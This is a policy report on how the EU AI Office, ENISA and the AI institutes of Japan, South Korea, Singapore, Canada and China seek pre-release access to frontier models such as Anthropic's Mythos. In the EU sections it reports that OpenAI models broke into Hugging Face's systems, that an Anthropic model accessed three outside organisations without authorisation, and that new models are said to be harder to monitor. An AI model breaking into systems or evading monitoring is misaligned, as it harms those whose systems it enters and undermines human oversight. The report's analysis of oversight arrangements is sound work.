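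An early draft of the Code asked signatories to arrange enough expert testing before deployment, "such as by the AI Office and appropriate third-party evaluators", according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the adopted Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless the developer has already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one or has made reasonable efforts and found no suitable evaluator.

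These evaluators should get generous access, including to the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. But a developer can meet the requirement by hiring a private firm, and the AI Office may then see only the results.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, thinks the Office depends too much on the developers' own criteria. One of her examples is the system card for GPT-6 Astra. When Astra refused a task in some tests of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming that the model could have done the task. This was a cautious choice and OpenAI partly disclosed it, but the company could have chosen otherwise. She wants the Office to publish a list of the points at which developers make such judgements, so that it can compare their answers.

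### Whether the law reaches an unreleased model

The Act does not plainly let the EU evaluate models before their release, and its definitions suggest that the EU cannot, although Stan's report described it as able to. Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* includes the definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 101* gives the definition of a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market. The Commission can demand access only from a provider of a general-purpose model. A new model still in development therefore seems to fall outside Article 92, even if the company already sells others in Europe.

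However, the July regulation allows urgent interim measures "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market", which would make little sense if the Commission could never act before a launch. But the Commission must first have preliminary grounds for thinking that the developer has broken the Act, and a power to delay a model is not the same as a power to test it.

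Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers models that companies use only internally. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that it may cover some of them. The question became urgent in July, when OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later reported that an "internal-only research model" had played the largest confirmed part. If Andrš is right, the AI Office could inspect some models months before their release, but no court has ruled on the question.

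A restricted release is easier to bring under the Act, because the definition of a general-purpose model applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". A developer that supplied a model to a few dozen European companies would probably be a provider under the Act. It could probably avoid that status, and so keep its most dangerous model away from EU inspectors, by supplying the model only to Americans.

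Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, but it is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.1. The AI Office could argue that the model was already on the European market under the name Fable, and demand to test it without Fable's filters. If it succeeded, it would have much the same model that Anthropic was withholding, though only after release.

The procedure is also slow for testing before a launch. The Office may need to request documents, find them insufficient, consult the Board and set a deadline, while the pre-release period may last only a few weeks. The Board met on 18 November and expects to meet again in early March, although Article 92 does not require the Office to wait for a meeting. As the text stands, the EU has a strong right to inspect models on its market, but it is doubtful that this right applies before release, so the EU will probably still need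 the developer's agreement for early access.

### The Mythos negotiations

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, almost four months before the AI Office could compel developers to give it access. The Office held talks with the company, but Sioli told the Parliament's internal market committee on 6 May that these had not led to access. She said her staff's analysis had found "significant capabilities" in the model. Since her staff could not run the model, they must have relied on what others had published or told them.

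Relations were poor at that point. Anthropic had declined to meet members of the Parliament and representatives of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Some officials played down the problem. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the committee that companies were already using weaker models to fix their software, and that the new ones were not "doomsday". Despina Spanou, a Commission official, warned against focusing only on Mythos, because other models would soon have similar abilities and many European organisations still had to do basic security work.

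OpenAI took advantage of the dispute. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led OpenAI's talks with the EU, wrote to the Commission in May to offer access to a new model that could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had also begun contacting member states. Osborne said the aim was to make sure that Europe's institutions, utilities and other important infrastructure were "properly defended". The offer was easy for OpenAI to make, and it made the company's main competitor look uncooperative. It also suggests that American developers could share such models with Europe that spring, at least to some extent.

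Over the last weekend of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing. ENISA would be the first EU body to get Mythos, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides then had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure, which a source close to the talks called the priority in Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. Regnier welcomed the offer and said the Commission was also intensifying its discussions with partners including the United States.

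The US government's role in the delay is only partly public. Anthropic held that it needed US clearance before giving any foreign government access, but public accounts do not show whether it had clearance when it invited ENISA. The US directive of 12 June then cut off foreign users before ENISA had received anything. Five days later, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, wrote that Europe was "queuing" for access to a threat to its own infrastructure. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) added that the United States could close even that queue overnight without consulting any Europeans.

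On 1 July, a day after the American controls ended, the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Negotiations over how far ENISA could use the model continued for two more months, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

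ENISA had Mythos 5 by 10 September, about three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners, but did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. Regnier credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" and said ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Astra had been public for only a week, so OpenAI had followed through on its offer quickly.

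The American directive was in force for 18 of the roughly 100 days between Anthropic's invitation and ENISA's access, so it cannot directly explain the whole delay. Its effect may have lasted longer, because Anthropic was still coordinating with US officials on foreign partners after the controls ended. But the companies and ENISA also had ordinary terms to settle, and Anthropic seems to have been slower than OpenAI to settle them.

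### Access for ENISA but not for the AI Office

Anthropic offered ENISA defensive access. ENISA helps protect European computer systems and does not regulate AI models. It can use Mythos 5 to look for weaknesses in software that Europeans use, then warn the organisations responsible. The Commission says ENISA is "testing" the model, but nothing the Commission has announced suggests that ENISA is checking whether Mythos could help someone make a biological weapon, or how well Anthropic's safeguards work in Polish or Greek.

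Those are questions for the AI Office, which needed testing access. The offers made in May did not give it that access, even though the Commission had asked for Mythos partly on the basis of the Office's future powers. ENISA could share its findings with the Office, but they would cover only part of what the Act means by systemic risk, and the terms of ENISA's access might limit what it can pass on.

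BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an article in the French trade press, places ENISA's access under Article 55 of the AI Act. But Article 55 lists the duties of developers whose models pose systemic risks, while Article 92 gives the Commission the power to demand access. The Commission has always described ENISA's access as a negotiated agreement. The law did not supply that access itself, though it may have strengthened the Commission's position in the talks, since the powers took effect about five weeks before the talks succeeded.

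### What the AI Office has done since August

When the powers took effect, the unit responsible for using them had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. UK AISI has far more staff and does not regulate companies. In April, Politico reported that officials inside the AI Office thought it had too few people and too little authority within the Commission to handle a major crisis. Christoph writes that Pour Demain, a non-profit that works on AI policy, recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing, and it can bring in outside experts.

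On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Developers whose models pose systemic risks got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, found the requests more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

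In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". The requests concerned two incidents that summer, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model accessed three outside organisations without authorisation. The Office had decided that the documents the two companies volunteered were not enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

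Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the difficult case is a model that escapes while a company is still testing it. This is close to the question of whether the Office can inspect a model before release. If OpenAI or Anthropic contested the requests on that ground, the outcome would help settle how early the EU's right of access begins.

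By late November the Commission had sent both companies further questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to go beyond information requests and use its powers to evaluate models, remove them from the market and impose fines. The signatories also wanted the EU to be able to check developers' claims about test results and computing power, because the Act's strictest duties depend largely on what developers declare about themselves.

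Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside developers' laboratories, according to Martino Lena. Such teams could see models long before launch, but the EU would probably need the developers' consent, for the same reasons that it is doubtful whether Article 92 applies before release.

Neither the Commission nor any developer had announced an Article 92 evaluation by early December. The EU has confirmed only that ENISA has access to Mythos 5 and OpenAI's models. The AI Office may have tested models privately, as UK AISI sometimes does, but if so, the signatories of the open letter did not know about it.

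### Too weak or too new?

These events may show that a legal right to inspect models is of little use without skilled testers and the consent of the developer's home government. CEPS argues that the EU has most of the law it needs but lacks an AI Office that can evaluate cyber abilities itself. An office that cannot test a model well has to rely on the developer's account of it, however much access it can demand.

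The June directive supports the part about consent. If the Commission had already had its powers that month and had ordered Anthropic to hand over Mythos 5, Anthropic would have had to break either European or American law. The EU's harshest measure, taking the model off the European market, would have achieved nothing, because the American government had already done that. A fine of 3% of turnover would have harmed the company, but probably less than defying the American government, which could shut down its main products everywhere.

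But the US government cannot be the whole explanation. OpenAI offered the Commission a powerful cyber model in May and supplied ENISA with its successors, so an American company could share early with the EU when it wanted to. Anthropic did not publicly cite weak testing skill as its reason for keeping Mythos from the Office. The Office may well be short of skill, but it has not yet had a model on which to demonstrate its ability.

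The other reading is that the powers are too new to judge. Nobody could have used them between April and July, so Anthropic's slowness in that period shows only how much the EU can achieve without them. Christoph compares them to the Digital Services Act, the EU law whose main duties for large online platforms began to apply in August 2023. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months and against several other companies later, but none of these cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph thinks they still changed companies' behaviour by showing that the Commission would investigate. By that standard, sending information requests after three weeks was fast.

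It is also too early to call Article 92 a failure. The Office normally has to ask for documents before it can evaluate a model for compliance, and it has spent the four months since August on that step.

More staff and a few completed evaluations would show whether the EU can inspect models on its market. They would not give it a clear right to see a model before release, because the Act's definitions leave that right in doubt. The newness of the EU's powers therefore explains why the AI Office has not tested Mythos 5 or Fable 5, but it is a much weaker explanation for why the office might not see their successors before release.

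### Whether fear of enforcement discourages early sharing

A developer may tell a regulator less than it would tell a partner. If UK AISI finds a serious flaw in an unreleased model, it usually reports the flaw and the developer fixes it. If the AI Office finds the same flaw, it might also conclude that the developer's risk assessment was inadequate, delay the launch or start a case that could end in a fine. Even an answer meant to help carries some risk, because the Commission can fine a developer for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Company lawyers would want to check everything before it was sent, which would make the quick, informal exchanges of joint testing difficult.

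Anthropic gave access to ENISA, which cannot fine it, and not to the AI Office. That fits this worry, but ENISA was the obvious choice anyway because Project Glasswing was for defenders. OpenAI, by contrast, made its offer directly to the Commission, which would soon be able to fine it. Neither company has said publicly that fear of enforcement affected its decision.

The Act also gives developers some reasons to share early. The Commission says it will place more trust in companies that sign the Code and will ask others for more information. If a developer promises during a structured dialogue to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and take no further action. A company that expects an inspection anyway may prefer to work with the Office to find a problem early rather than defend itself against a formal complaint later.

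Experience in the US suggests that companies may share even under threat of punishment. Anthropic responded to the June directive by promising to cooperate on future models. But US officials could reward that cooperation by letting its products return to the market. The EU cannot offer approval in exchange for early access, because developers do not need the AI Office's permission to launch a model in Europe.

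## Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada: cooperation agreements and what they deliver

Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada each have an AI institute and good relations with the United States, but their institutes don't do the pre-release testing of new models that Britain's institute does. They have mostly got agreements to exchange knowledge with developers. Three of the four governments also got access to Anthropic's Mythos for cyber defence, eight weeks after the company announced it.

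### Japan

Japan's 2024 innovation strategy made the country's AI Safety Institute the government's central body for AI safety, according to Japan AI Safety Institute (2025). Anthropic signed a memorandum with the institute on 29 October 2025. Under it, the two sides share what they have learned about ways "for companies to evaluate" their models, according to the summary in Japan AI Safety Institute's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025). In that wording, the companies evaluate the models and the institute helps improve the methods.

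The summary does not mention early access, which NIST had announced as part of the 2024 American memoranda. It may omit some terms, but it would be odd to leave out a promise of access to unreleased models.

Anthropic announced the memorandum along with the opening of its Tokyo office. It described the work with Japan as collaboration on evaluation methods and on monitoring trends. It cited the American and British work on Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its example of governments testing a model.

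OpenAI's memorandum with the Japan AI Safety Institute, signed on 29 May 2026, is even looser. The two sides agreed to "explore opportunities for cooperation", exchange views and keep up a dialogue on safety and cybersecurity, according to the institute's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026).

The day before Anthropic signed, the American and Japanese governments agreed a Technology Prosperity Deal, whose text appears in the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025). The deal would "refocus the partnership" between CAISI and the Japanese institute on "metrology and standards innovation", according to the White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025). The two institutes would therefore work mainly on how to test models. "Refocus" suggests that the Americans wanted less of something else, plausibly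 joint testing for dangers, but the White House did not say so.

But Japan's deal can't explain why it had less access than Britain. Britain had signed a very similar deal a month earlier, according to AIP (2025), the American Institute of Physics' science policy news service, and UK AISI continued to test unreleased models.

Japan's cyber defenders did better at securing access than its AI institute. On 12 May 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, that the Japanese government and Japanese companies would get access to Anthropic's Mythos model within two weeks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* (2026). Bessent probably also told Japan's three largest banks during the same visit, according to a Nikkei story cited in Reuters' *Japan's megabanks set to access Anthropic's Mythos as soon as this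 month* (2026).

Japan got access on 2 June, about a week later than Bessent had said. Katayama confirmed that the government and several financial institutions were among the roughly 150 organisations Anthropic had just added to Project Glasswing, according to Jiji Press's *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*. The digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, welcomed "the expanded access for like-minded nations". The National Cybersecurity Office took charge of working with companies on repairs, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026).

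Although Mythos is a private company's product, a US cabinet member told Japan when the model would arrive. This is some of the clearest evidence that the US government helped decide which foreign governments got it.

### South Korea

The Korean AI Safety Institute and OpenAI signed a memorandum in June 2026. It was OpenAI's fourth with a national institute, after those with the United States, Britain and Japan, according to The Korea Times (2026). They will share methods and benchmarks for testing AI in high-risk fields and exchange technical information to build tests suited to the Korean language and society. They left the specific tasks and timetable for later talks, according to DigitalToday, a Korean technology news site.

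Anthropic signed a memorandum with South Korea's science ministry the same month and announced it with the opening of its Seoul office (Anthropic, 2026). Of the agreements with these four countries, this one comes closest to providing for model testing. The ministry said it would use the memorandum to assess the safety and misuse of models in Korean. The Korean institute and Anthropic agreed to cooperate on evaluating models and autonomous agents, including by red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), according to DigitalToday (2026). The terms neither bar Anthropic from supplying an unreleased model nor commit it to doing so.

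South Korea also signed a technology deal with the United States in October 2025. Digital Watch's *Alliance science pact lifts US–Korea cooperation on AI, quantum, 6G, and space* describes it as non-binding and says it links CAISI with the Korean institute through joint work on metrology and standards. CAISI's partnership with the Korean institute is therefore much like its partnership with the Japanese one.

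The Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), which works on cyber defence, got access to powerful models before South Korea's AI institute had signed any agreement. In spring 2026, South Korea and Japan joined GTAC, a programme through which OpenAI gives governments its latest models for cyber defence. The United States and Canada had already joined. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said in Seoul that advanced cyber abilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few". According to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Becomes Third Country Globally to Join OpenAI GTAC*, South Korea was still asking to join Project Glasswing at that point, and no Korean organisation was a member.

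On 3 June, South Korea's science ministry confirmed that KISA had access to Mythos. The Financial Times named Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and SK Telecom among the other new members, according to Reuters. Nine days later, the United States issued a directive that barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. Herald Business reported that the directive directly affected the Korean agencies and companies that had just joined.

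Anthropic announced its memorandum with the Korean ministry on 17 June, five days into the shutdown. On that day it could not legally have shown Mythos 5 to a Korean official, whatever the two sides had agreed.

### Singapore

Singapore's AI Safety Institute is the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, according to *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* by the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI). The institute works closely with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency.

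On 12 June 2026, the day of the American directive, IMDA signed a memorandum with Microsoft that directly addresses access. The two will research AI agents together, build tests in several languages and share what they learn. They will also write a white paper with the institute and other agencies on how governments and infrastructure operators can "responsibly structure access" to frontier models, including for safety testing. According to TechNode Global, the paper will cover what governments need and what developers must consider when supplying a model.

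IMDA and Microsoft have therefore agreed only to study access, which Microsoft has not promised. Lee (2026), in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*, notes that Microsoft is not a leading frontier developer like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. IMDA replied that Microsoft has its own models and also sells OpenAI's and Anthropic's through its cloud service. But Microsoft probably cannot share unfinished versions of models it only resells, so it could at most offer Singapore early versions of its own.

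Anthropic's memorandum with MDDI, signed on 14 October, is the only one of these agreements whose limits a developer has stated publicly. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the region, said it does not give Singapore priority access to models before their commercial release (Young and Yeo, 2026, *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore*). It does cover testing and evaluation. The work includes technical exchanges on testing standards and incident response (Telecompaper, *Anthropic opens Singapore office and agrees AI cooperation with govt*).

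Singapore had several points in its favour as a tester. Anthropic had worked with its institutions on safety since 2023, including a red-teaming project in English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil. Dale Finlay, Anthropic's manager for South-East Asia, praised the government's "years of work testing and evaluating models". Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, had led a US$30 billion investment round in Anthropic in February. Singapore also ranked second among 121 countries in Claude use relative to population, according to Koh (2026), in *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*.

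Singapore's other agreements with leading developers are mostly about using AI. MDDI says its memorandum with OpenAI commits the company to spend more than S$300 million, mainly on an applied AI laboratory, training and wider public use. Google and IMDA are building safety benchmarks in several languages, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore and Google expand partnership on frontier AI deployment*.

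On 5 May the Singaporean government told parliament that it did not have Mythos and knew of no local bank that did. "Without direct access, we cannot test the model ourselves", it said. It was relying on published evaluations, threat intelligence and its contacts with the major developers, according to MDDI (2026). It is unclear whether Singapore got the model later, because Anthropic did not name most of the organisations it gave access to in June. By October any organisation in Singapore could apply to Anthropic's cyber verification programme, but the programme was also open to organisations elsewhere.

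### Canada

Canada announced its institute in November 2024 to evaluate advanced models, develop testing methods and contribute to international work on AI safety, according to *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. The institute is part of the federal innovation department. The research organisation CIFAR funds outside scientists, and the National Research Council works on questions such as cybersecurity, according to The Logic, a Canadian business news site. Before the institute opened, Ottawa had agreed with the British institute to exchange staff and use British computing power, The Logic reported from the May 2024 Seoul summit.

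In April 2026 the AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols". He said it was working on a report and promised that "we will get accountability", according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*. The term "protocols" is vague, but a letter OpenAI sent Solomon in February suggests he meant the procedures covered by its commitments there. Those commitments concerned when OpenAI would refer dangerous users to the police, how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress and how to detect people who repeatedly break its rules.

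If those are the protocols, the institute was reviewing how a company treats its users. That is worth checking, and neither CAISI nor UK AISI is known for doing it. But reading those procedures would not show the institute whether OpenAI's next model can write malicious code.

Canada's institute also seems to have had no general memorandum with OpenAI or Anthropic by mid-2026. OpenAI signed its first four memoranda with the American, British, Japanese and Korean institutes. When Anthropic signed with Australia that spring, GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026) compared the agreement to Anthropic's arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes, and did not mention Canada's. The Canadian institute has signed more agreements with its counterparts abroad, including one with the Korean institute in July, which Khan (2026) reports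 in *Canada, South Korea sign AI safety and innovation agreement*.

Yet Canada was ahead of the other three in access for cyber defence. It joined OpenAI's programme before Japan and South Korea. On 2 June Solomon announced that the government had access to Mythos through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, according to Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026). The centre is a branch of the Communications Security Establishment, an intelligence agency. Solomon had cited the abilities of both the centre and the AI institute after meeting Anthropic about Mythos in April, according to The Logic, but he named only the centre in the June announcement.

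### The governments' case for access

Officials in these countries make three main arguments, and the one about language is most relevant to testing before release. A safeguard trained mostly on English may fail in Korean or Tamil, and an American tester might never notice. The Korean memoranda, the Singaporean red-teaming project and the Microsoft agreement all include work on languages other than English. An institute could do this work after release, but its citizens would already be using the model.

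One argument for access is that countries need it to defend critical infrastructure. Japan counts 15 industries as critical, including electricity and water, and the former digital minister Masaaki Taira urged the government to consider extending the use of Mythos across them. In South Korea, Samsung and SK Hynix began using Mythos to look for threats to their systems, amid concern about leaks of semiconductor designs, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Enters the 'Semiconductor Security War'... Samsung, SK hynix Deploy Mythos*. Before the Koreans had access, critics there had warned that countries not on Anthropic's list could be left "fully exposed to AI-driven hacking threats", according to the same newspaper's *Actively Seeking Participation in "Project Glasswing"*.

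These are better reasons to give a model to KISA or a power company than to an AI institute, which does not repair software. IMDA did not distinguish between the two when it said that earlier access would let trusted partners "strengthen defences against AI-enabled exploitation".

All four countries also depend on foreign models, but Singapore and South Korea have responded differently. After the June directive, a Singaporean member of parliament asked how the country would keep its access if the United States imposed further restrictions. The government answered that export controls and geopolitics would continue to shape access to the most advanced models, but that most users did not need those models and it would buy from several suppliers (MDDI, 2026). In South Korea, the shock of Mythos increased support for building a Korean AI model for security, according to The Asia Business Daily's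 *AI Security Sovereignty Shaken by 'Mythos Shock'*.

Neither plan would let an institute test an American model before release. A country that can switch suppliers has something to bargain with, but Singapore's market is small and few companies make models as good as the American ones.

### Why developers might still say no

No developer has publicly explained why these four institutes get less than the British one. Sellitto told reporters what Singapore would not receive, but neither newspaper reported a reason. The developers' likely reasons must be inferred from how they behave elsewhere.

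Two governments already test Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for biological and cyber dangers, so testing by a third might take up the companies' time and find little new. A developer might also worry about precedent. If it gave Japan two weeks with a model, it would need some reason to refuse South Korea, Canada and Australia, and limiting access to the United States and Britain is easier to maintain than limiting it to a group of five.

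Getting American approval also takes effort. A company that has to ask Washington about each country separately will probably ask first about the countries it gains most from.

Security may matter too, especially since the accident at UK AISI in July 2026 led Anthropic to demand stricter conditions from outside testers. But Anthropic had given Korean companies and Japanese banks access to Mythos in June, so it presumably thought some organisations in those countries could keep a model secure.

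These reasons apply mostly to tests of dangerous abilities and are much less convincing for tests of safeguards in other languages. Korean testers could try to break a nearly finished model's filters over a remote connection while American and British testers did their own work. That would add little risk of a leak and need not delay the launch. The developer would still have to answer the Korean testers' questions and fix the flaws they found, but its existing testers would probably have missed those flaws.

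### What the differences track

| Country | Agreements with American developers | What the published terms cover | Access for cyber defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Anthropic (October 2025), OpenAI (May 2026) | Exchange of testing methods; dialogue | OpenAI's programme (spring 2026); Mythos (June 2026) |
| South Korea | OpenAI and Anthropic (June 2026) | Testing methods; Korean-language risks; red-teaming of agents | OpenAI's programme (spring 2026); Mythos (June 2026) |
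| Singapore | OpenAI and Google (May 2026), Microsoft (June 2026), Anthropic (October 2026) | Joint research; a white paper on access; no priority access from Anthropic | No Mythos on 5 May 2026; later position unclear |
| Canada | Apparently no general memorandum with OpenAI or Anthropic by mid-2026 | Review of OpenAI's "protocols" | OpenAI's programme (before Japan and South Korea); Mythos (June 2026) |

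None of the announcements of these arrangements mentions any of the four institutes testing an unreleased model. The institutes may have run such tests privately, though The Star's report on Mythos rules this out for that model up to May.

Differences in skill do not seem to explain who got what access. Anthropic praised Singapore's testing more warmly than anyone else's, though it did so at an office launch, where praise is easy to give. Singapore still had no announced access to Mythos and had been explicitly refused priority. Anthropic gave Mythos to cyber agencies, banks and companies, which it chose for what they could repair.

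All of these arrangements were voluntary. Singapore's Cybersecurity Act lets its Cyber Security Agency give orders to the owners of critical infrastructure, but that power doesn't help it obtain models from developers in San Francisco. Canada is the only case where the prospect of legislation may have influenced a developer. OpenAI gave Canada's institute access to its protocols during the same months that the Canadian government was working on privacy and online safety laws, including a bill that would cover AI chatbots.

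Anthropic seems to time its agreements with governments for business reasons. It signed memoranda with Japan, South Korea and Singapore, each within days of opening an office there. This timing is what we would expect if the company wanted good relations with the governments of its new markets, not if the institutes had suddenly become good at testing. However, Anthropic's sales in a country have not secured early access to models for its government, and Singapore's large investment in the company hasn't either.

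Access for cyber defence tracks a country's ties to Washington most closely. Canada, which has shared intelligence with the United States for decades, joined OpenAI's programme first. Japan and South Korea, both US treaty allies, came next. Singapore is a close partner but not a treaty ally, and it has no announced place in either OpenAI's programme or Project Glasswing. Four countries are too few to prove much, and Singapore may have joined without an announcement. But Bessent's message to Tokyo and the June directive both show how Washington could produce this sequence.

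Britain's institute tests unreleased models and Canada's apparently does not. Closeness to the United States cannot explain this, because both countries belong to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership with it and Canada's cyber defenders got the restricted models. The two institutes differ more in age. Canada's began in November 2024, a year after Britain's. By then Anthropic and OpenAI had already signed agreements with the American institute and were working with the British one, so a new institute had to offer something those two lacked. That would have been especially hard for an English-speaking one.

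## China: outside the arrangement, with its own review of models

No American developer is known to have given a Chinese institute an unreleased model, and no Chinese developer is known to have given one to CAISI, UK AISI or another Western institute. Early tests are often secret, so either may have happened, but both sides' public statements and actions are consistent with no such access.

### Why American developers keep their models from China

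A Chinese institute has less access than even Singapore's, which can buy American models once they are on sale. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, and since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused to serve companies elsewhere that Chinese owners control.

Export controls are one of three reasons American officials and companies give for keeping models from China. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to send the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models abroad. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply. The directive against Anthropic in June 2026 covered all foreigners but lasted 18 days. Neither measure is now in force, but an American company would take a large risk by giving China a model that officials might want to keep even from Britain.

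Another reason is the fear of copying. A developer can copy a stronger model through distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger one's answers. The blog post *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* quotes a memorandum of 23 April 2026 in which the White House argued that secret distillation lets foreign companies sell models that "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost". The post disputes that such models only appear comparable. It reports that GLM-5.1, a Chinese model allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, beat Opus on a private test of finding and exploiting real flaws. If that is right, copying is either more effective than the White House thought or only part of how Chinese companies are catching up.

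Distillation requires a great many of a model's answers, so a developer could guard against it by limiting how many requests a tester sends. Such a limit would not address military rivalry, because a Chinese institute that learned early what a model can do could still tell the Chinese armed forces. American officials talk about Chinese AI in terms of this rivalry. When CAISI published its first tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called them an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", according to NIST.

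### Why Western institutes do not get Chinese models early

In August 2026, the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, gave early access to its GLM-5.3 model, apparently only to Chinese testers. It announced the model on 14 August and held back the weights (the trained parameters) for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, called Z.ai the first Chinese developer to publicly delay releasing a model's weights for safety reasons.

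ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names the outside testers as Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several security firms, including Qi An Xin and a Tencent laboratory. They used the model to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS. The reporters Baptista and Chen write that Z.ai also planned to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users through a "trusted access" programme. Z.ai's arrangement looks much like Anthropic's Project Glasswing, except that the known partners are all Chinese.

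UK AISI and CAISI published their joint test of Kimi K3 before Moonshot AI had released the weights, but this is not necessarily an exception, because the model was already on sale and they could have tested it as customers. NIST says they ran only some of their cyber tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", and UK AISI planned to test the model more fully once the weights were public. If Moonshot had given them special help, they probably would not have had to wait.

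Chinese developers have not explained publicly why they do not share models before release. They have little to gain, because CAISI's approval would not open the American market to them. They also take a risk, because CAISI's findings can be used against them. Lutnick cited the DeepSeek results as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

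China presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as its counterpart to the Western institutes in February 2025, at the time of the Paris AI summit. The association is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that it mainly represented China in international discussions and advised the government. The association has no known legal power to test a model before launch, and China is not in the international network of institutes.

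Some of its members can test for severe dangers. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a study of leading Chinese and American models that covered hacking, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. The American models were already public, so the laboratory is in a similar position to an institute in Tokyo or Ottawa, with the added difficulty that American companies do not want it as a customer.

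### What Chinese officials examine before launch

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, has the real power over launches. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register before it offers the Chinese public a service that could influence public opinion. In practice, that includes any general chatbot. Officials can also require the company to explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work.

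A technical standard from February 2024 sets out the assessment, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 version works roughly like this:

1. The company checks samples of its training data for illegal content and draws up a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords.
2. It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. They range from subversion and discrimination to breaches of privacy and trade secrets.
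3. It puts at least 1,000 of these questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
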